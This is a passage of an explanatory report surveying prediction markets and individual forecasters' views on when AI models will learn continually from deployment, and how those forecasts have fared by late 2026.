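That is 15 points lower, even though no one's view of the technology changed. The rapid progress of 2026 might justify a higher figure.

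A companion bet on Manifold, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25% on 25 March 2026, with three traders. It is carelessly worded. Its title and closing date point to the end of 2026, but its rules repeat the 2028 deadline, so under the rules both bets should have had the same price.

Two other Manifold markets are about continual learning in a looser sense. *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* was at 40% in late October 2025. It requires a conceptual advance that is widely accepted as real and used in publicly accessible models, so an impressive result in a paper isn't enough. The other market is the option "a significant advance in continual learning" in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* Its creator is looking for a model that remembers facts or skills over a long period as a person does, without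 the glaring memory errors of the agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. A good enough notes file could meet that standard. The creator plans to settle the question around 1 January 2027.

### What individual forecasters predicted

In June 2025 Patel gave a median date of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, in any white-collar work. Patel's example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand the podcast's audience and Patel's preferences as well as a human editor would. Using the same definition, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance of such AI by the end of 2028.

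Both forecasters were predicting the same thing, so they do disagree. Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding and then AI research, so advances that intuitively seemed likely in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Neither said whether the model's weights would have to change.

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, the leading company's model is trained with RL almost continuously by early 2027, and its weights change every day. A company could retrain a model that often using only practice tasks, so the scenario could come true with very little learning from users.

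Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was far more cautious in an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 17 October 2025. He used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but thought it would take about a decade, until around 2035, to fix their shortcomings, including the lack of continual learning. Because his forecast covers several problems, continual learning could be solved sooner. Karpathy also listed computer use among the shortcomings. The best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during the 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed.

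Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic. Transformer reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, but he didn't say when it would be solved. In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, said it would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both may know of unpublished results, but Anthropic benefits when people expect rapid progress.

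Several forecasters expected models to learn from deployment mainly through notes and long contexts. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in August 2025 that language models would certainly learn continually, though not the way humans do. Lambert thought that reasoning models with good retrieval would look indistinguishable from models that learn continually, and that their grasp of context would start to seem magical within 18 months. Mowshowitz also expected notes and skills to be enough, and thought in February 2026 that this would be clear within the year. The researcher Daniel Paleka proposed putting all useful feedback in a notes file and turning any section that grew too long into a skill, without updating the model's weights.

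The policy writer Dean Ball reported that when he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched through older projects on the same machine. Once, it found that a dataset had needed an unobvious preparation step two months earlier, and it included that step in its plan for the new work. Ball counted this as on-the-job learning and concluded that no breakthrough was necessary. Patel's imaginary video editor would need far more, including a sense of what works for an audience, but a programmer might reasonably say the problem is already half solved.

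At the other extreme, Steven Byrnes thinks it much more likely than not that researchers will eventually build AI whose algorithms broadly resemble the brain's. Such a system would have no separate training phase. It would learn the same way before and after release, so it wouldn't need notes.

According to Zhang Yaqi's account of their September 2026 conversation with Patel, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill would count continual learning as solved only once new releases came every hour. Millidge didn't expect a company to keep updating one model forever, because a base model eventually stops improving and somebody has to train a new one.

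### How the predictions have fared

The clearest failed forecast came from a pseudonymous forecaster, who in 2025 gave about 75% odds that by 1 February 2026 a small language model would perform at GPT-4's level while constantly updating its own weights. No publicly known model did this by the deadline.

Douglas's prediction has less than four weeks left to come true. It will almost certainly be wrong if "solved" means that a frontier model's weights improve from ordinary use without harming its other abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tested as fixed checkpoints, and in September Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill still described the solution as being in the future. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people commonly assume, but it likens current models to people with amnesia. Sutton and Javed still considered the problem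 open in October 2026. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's page about their interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method called continual backprop, but frontier companies have not publicly adopted the method.

If good notes count, Douglas has a better case. Agents now routinely carry lessons from one project to the next, as Ball's did. But on *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience, and newer models may or may not have closed the rest of the gap. Mowshowitz's prediction has the same problem, since memory with frozen weights is clearly useful but may not be enough.

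Patel's own test was still unmet on 24 November 2026, almost a year and a half into the forecast, because GPT-6 couldn't take over the video editing. This is one employer's judgment of one job, but Patel had chosen the example in advance.

The daily updates in *AI 2027* are due in the next few months. In 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and at that slower pace the same events would take

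$$\frac{21}{0.9}\approx23\ \text{months}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{21}{0.7}=30\ \text{months}$$

which moves the date to between March and October 2027. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has happened. A company could update an internal model every day and publish only an occasional checkpoint, and its customers would see an ordinary series of releases.

### Revised forecasts in November 2026

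Patel's overall timeline is much shorter than it was in June 2025. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. Patel hasn't given a new date for the video editor, but an AI that matched every expert could presumably learn an editor's job, so the old median of 2032 no longer fits these forecasts.

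Patel's view changed mostly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which offers little support for the idea that models will learn from live use. Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work, but now expects automated researchers to fix the problem. They would fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and this would lead to better learning without the need for live users.

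Kokotajlo's view has moved less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, unless something substantially slows the companies down. Full automation would then fairly quickly remove weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data, leaving AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience. The 2027 estimate is consistent with the earlier forecast of a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

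Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who took the other side, gives only a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will accelerate itself in this way within three years, and has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil doubts that better software can sustain the acceleration for long if computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. If Erdil is right, new data from outside the laboratory will stay valuable for longer than it would in an early, fast takeoff, and companies will have more reason to learn from deployment. Erdil didn't draw this conclusion in the debate, but it follows fairly naturally from the argument.

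### The same forecasts, sorted by route

Much of the apparent disagreement shrinks when the forecasts stand next to the kind of learning each one describes.

| Route | Forecasts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release-cycle retraining | Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill: releases speed up until they become a rapid loop | No date |
| Rapid retraining loop | *AI 2027*: daily weight changes by early 2027 | Due soon, hard to verify |
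| Per-session weight updates | Manifold's two bets on top-ten models | No known product qualifies |
| Per-session weight updates | The pseudonymous forecast of a small model | Missed |
| Per-session weight updates, or learning that never stops | Byrnes; Sutton and Javed | No date |
| Memory with frozen weights | Lambert, Mowshowitz, Ball, Paleka, Hammond | Useful now, not yet a full substitute |
| Route left open | Patel, Kokotajlo, Karpathy | Patel's test unmet |
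| Route left open | Douglas, Amodei | Depends on what counts as solved |
| Route left open | The survey; Manifold's bets on a breakthrough and on 2026 | The two bets close within weeks |

(Erdil's forecast is missing because it concerns automation in general.)

Lambert and Karpathy, for instance, may not disagree about any observable fact, since Lambert described a system that retrieves the right context and Karpathy was thinking of an agent that could do an employee's job. Mowshowitz could be right that notes will be enough for most users even if the Manifold market on weight updates resolves yes. The 2025 disagreement between Patel and Kokotajlo is substantive, as is the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because both pairs differ about how fast AI research will go.

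None of the rows forecasts the share of the training signal that will come from deployment. An assistant could meet every condition of the Manifold bet by changing a tiny add-on after each chat, while its maker trained the main model almost entirely on simulated tasks. A company could also take most of its post-training data from users but release one frozen model every three months, which would not resolve any bet on per-session updates to "yes". A forecast of the share would need an agreed measure, such as compute or performance gained, and a developer willing to publish it.

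Forecasters might do badly even on a well-posed question of this kind. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They did well on most benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual figure. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so these results are no reason to trust one group over the other.

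Forecasters can extend past trends in benchmark scores, but companies publish no such trend for their use of deployment data. How much they use will depend on customers' contracts and privacy law as well as on what works. That makes it seem harder to forecast than a benchmark score and more like revenue, which the people who knew the benchmarks best got wrong by almost half.
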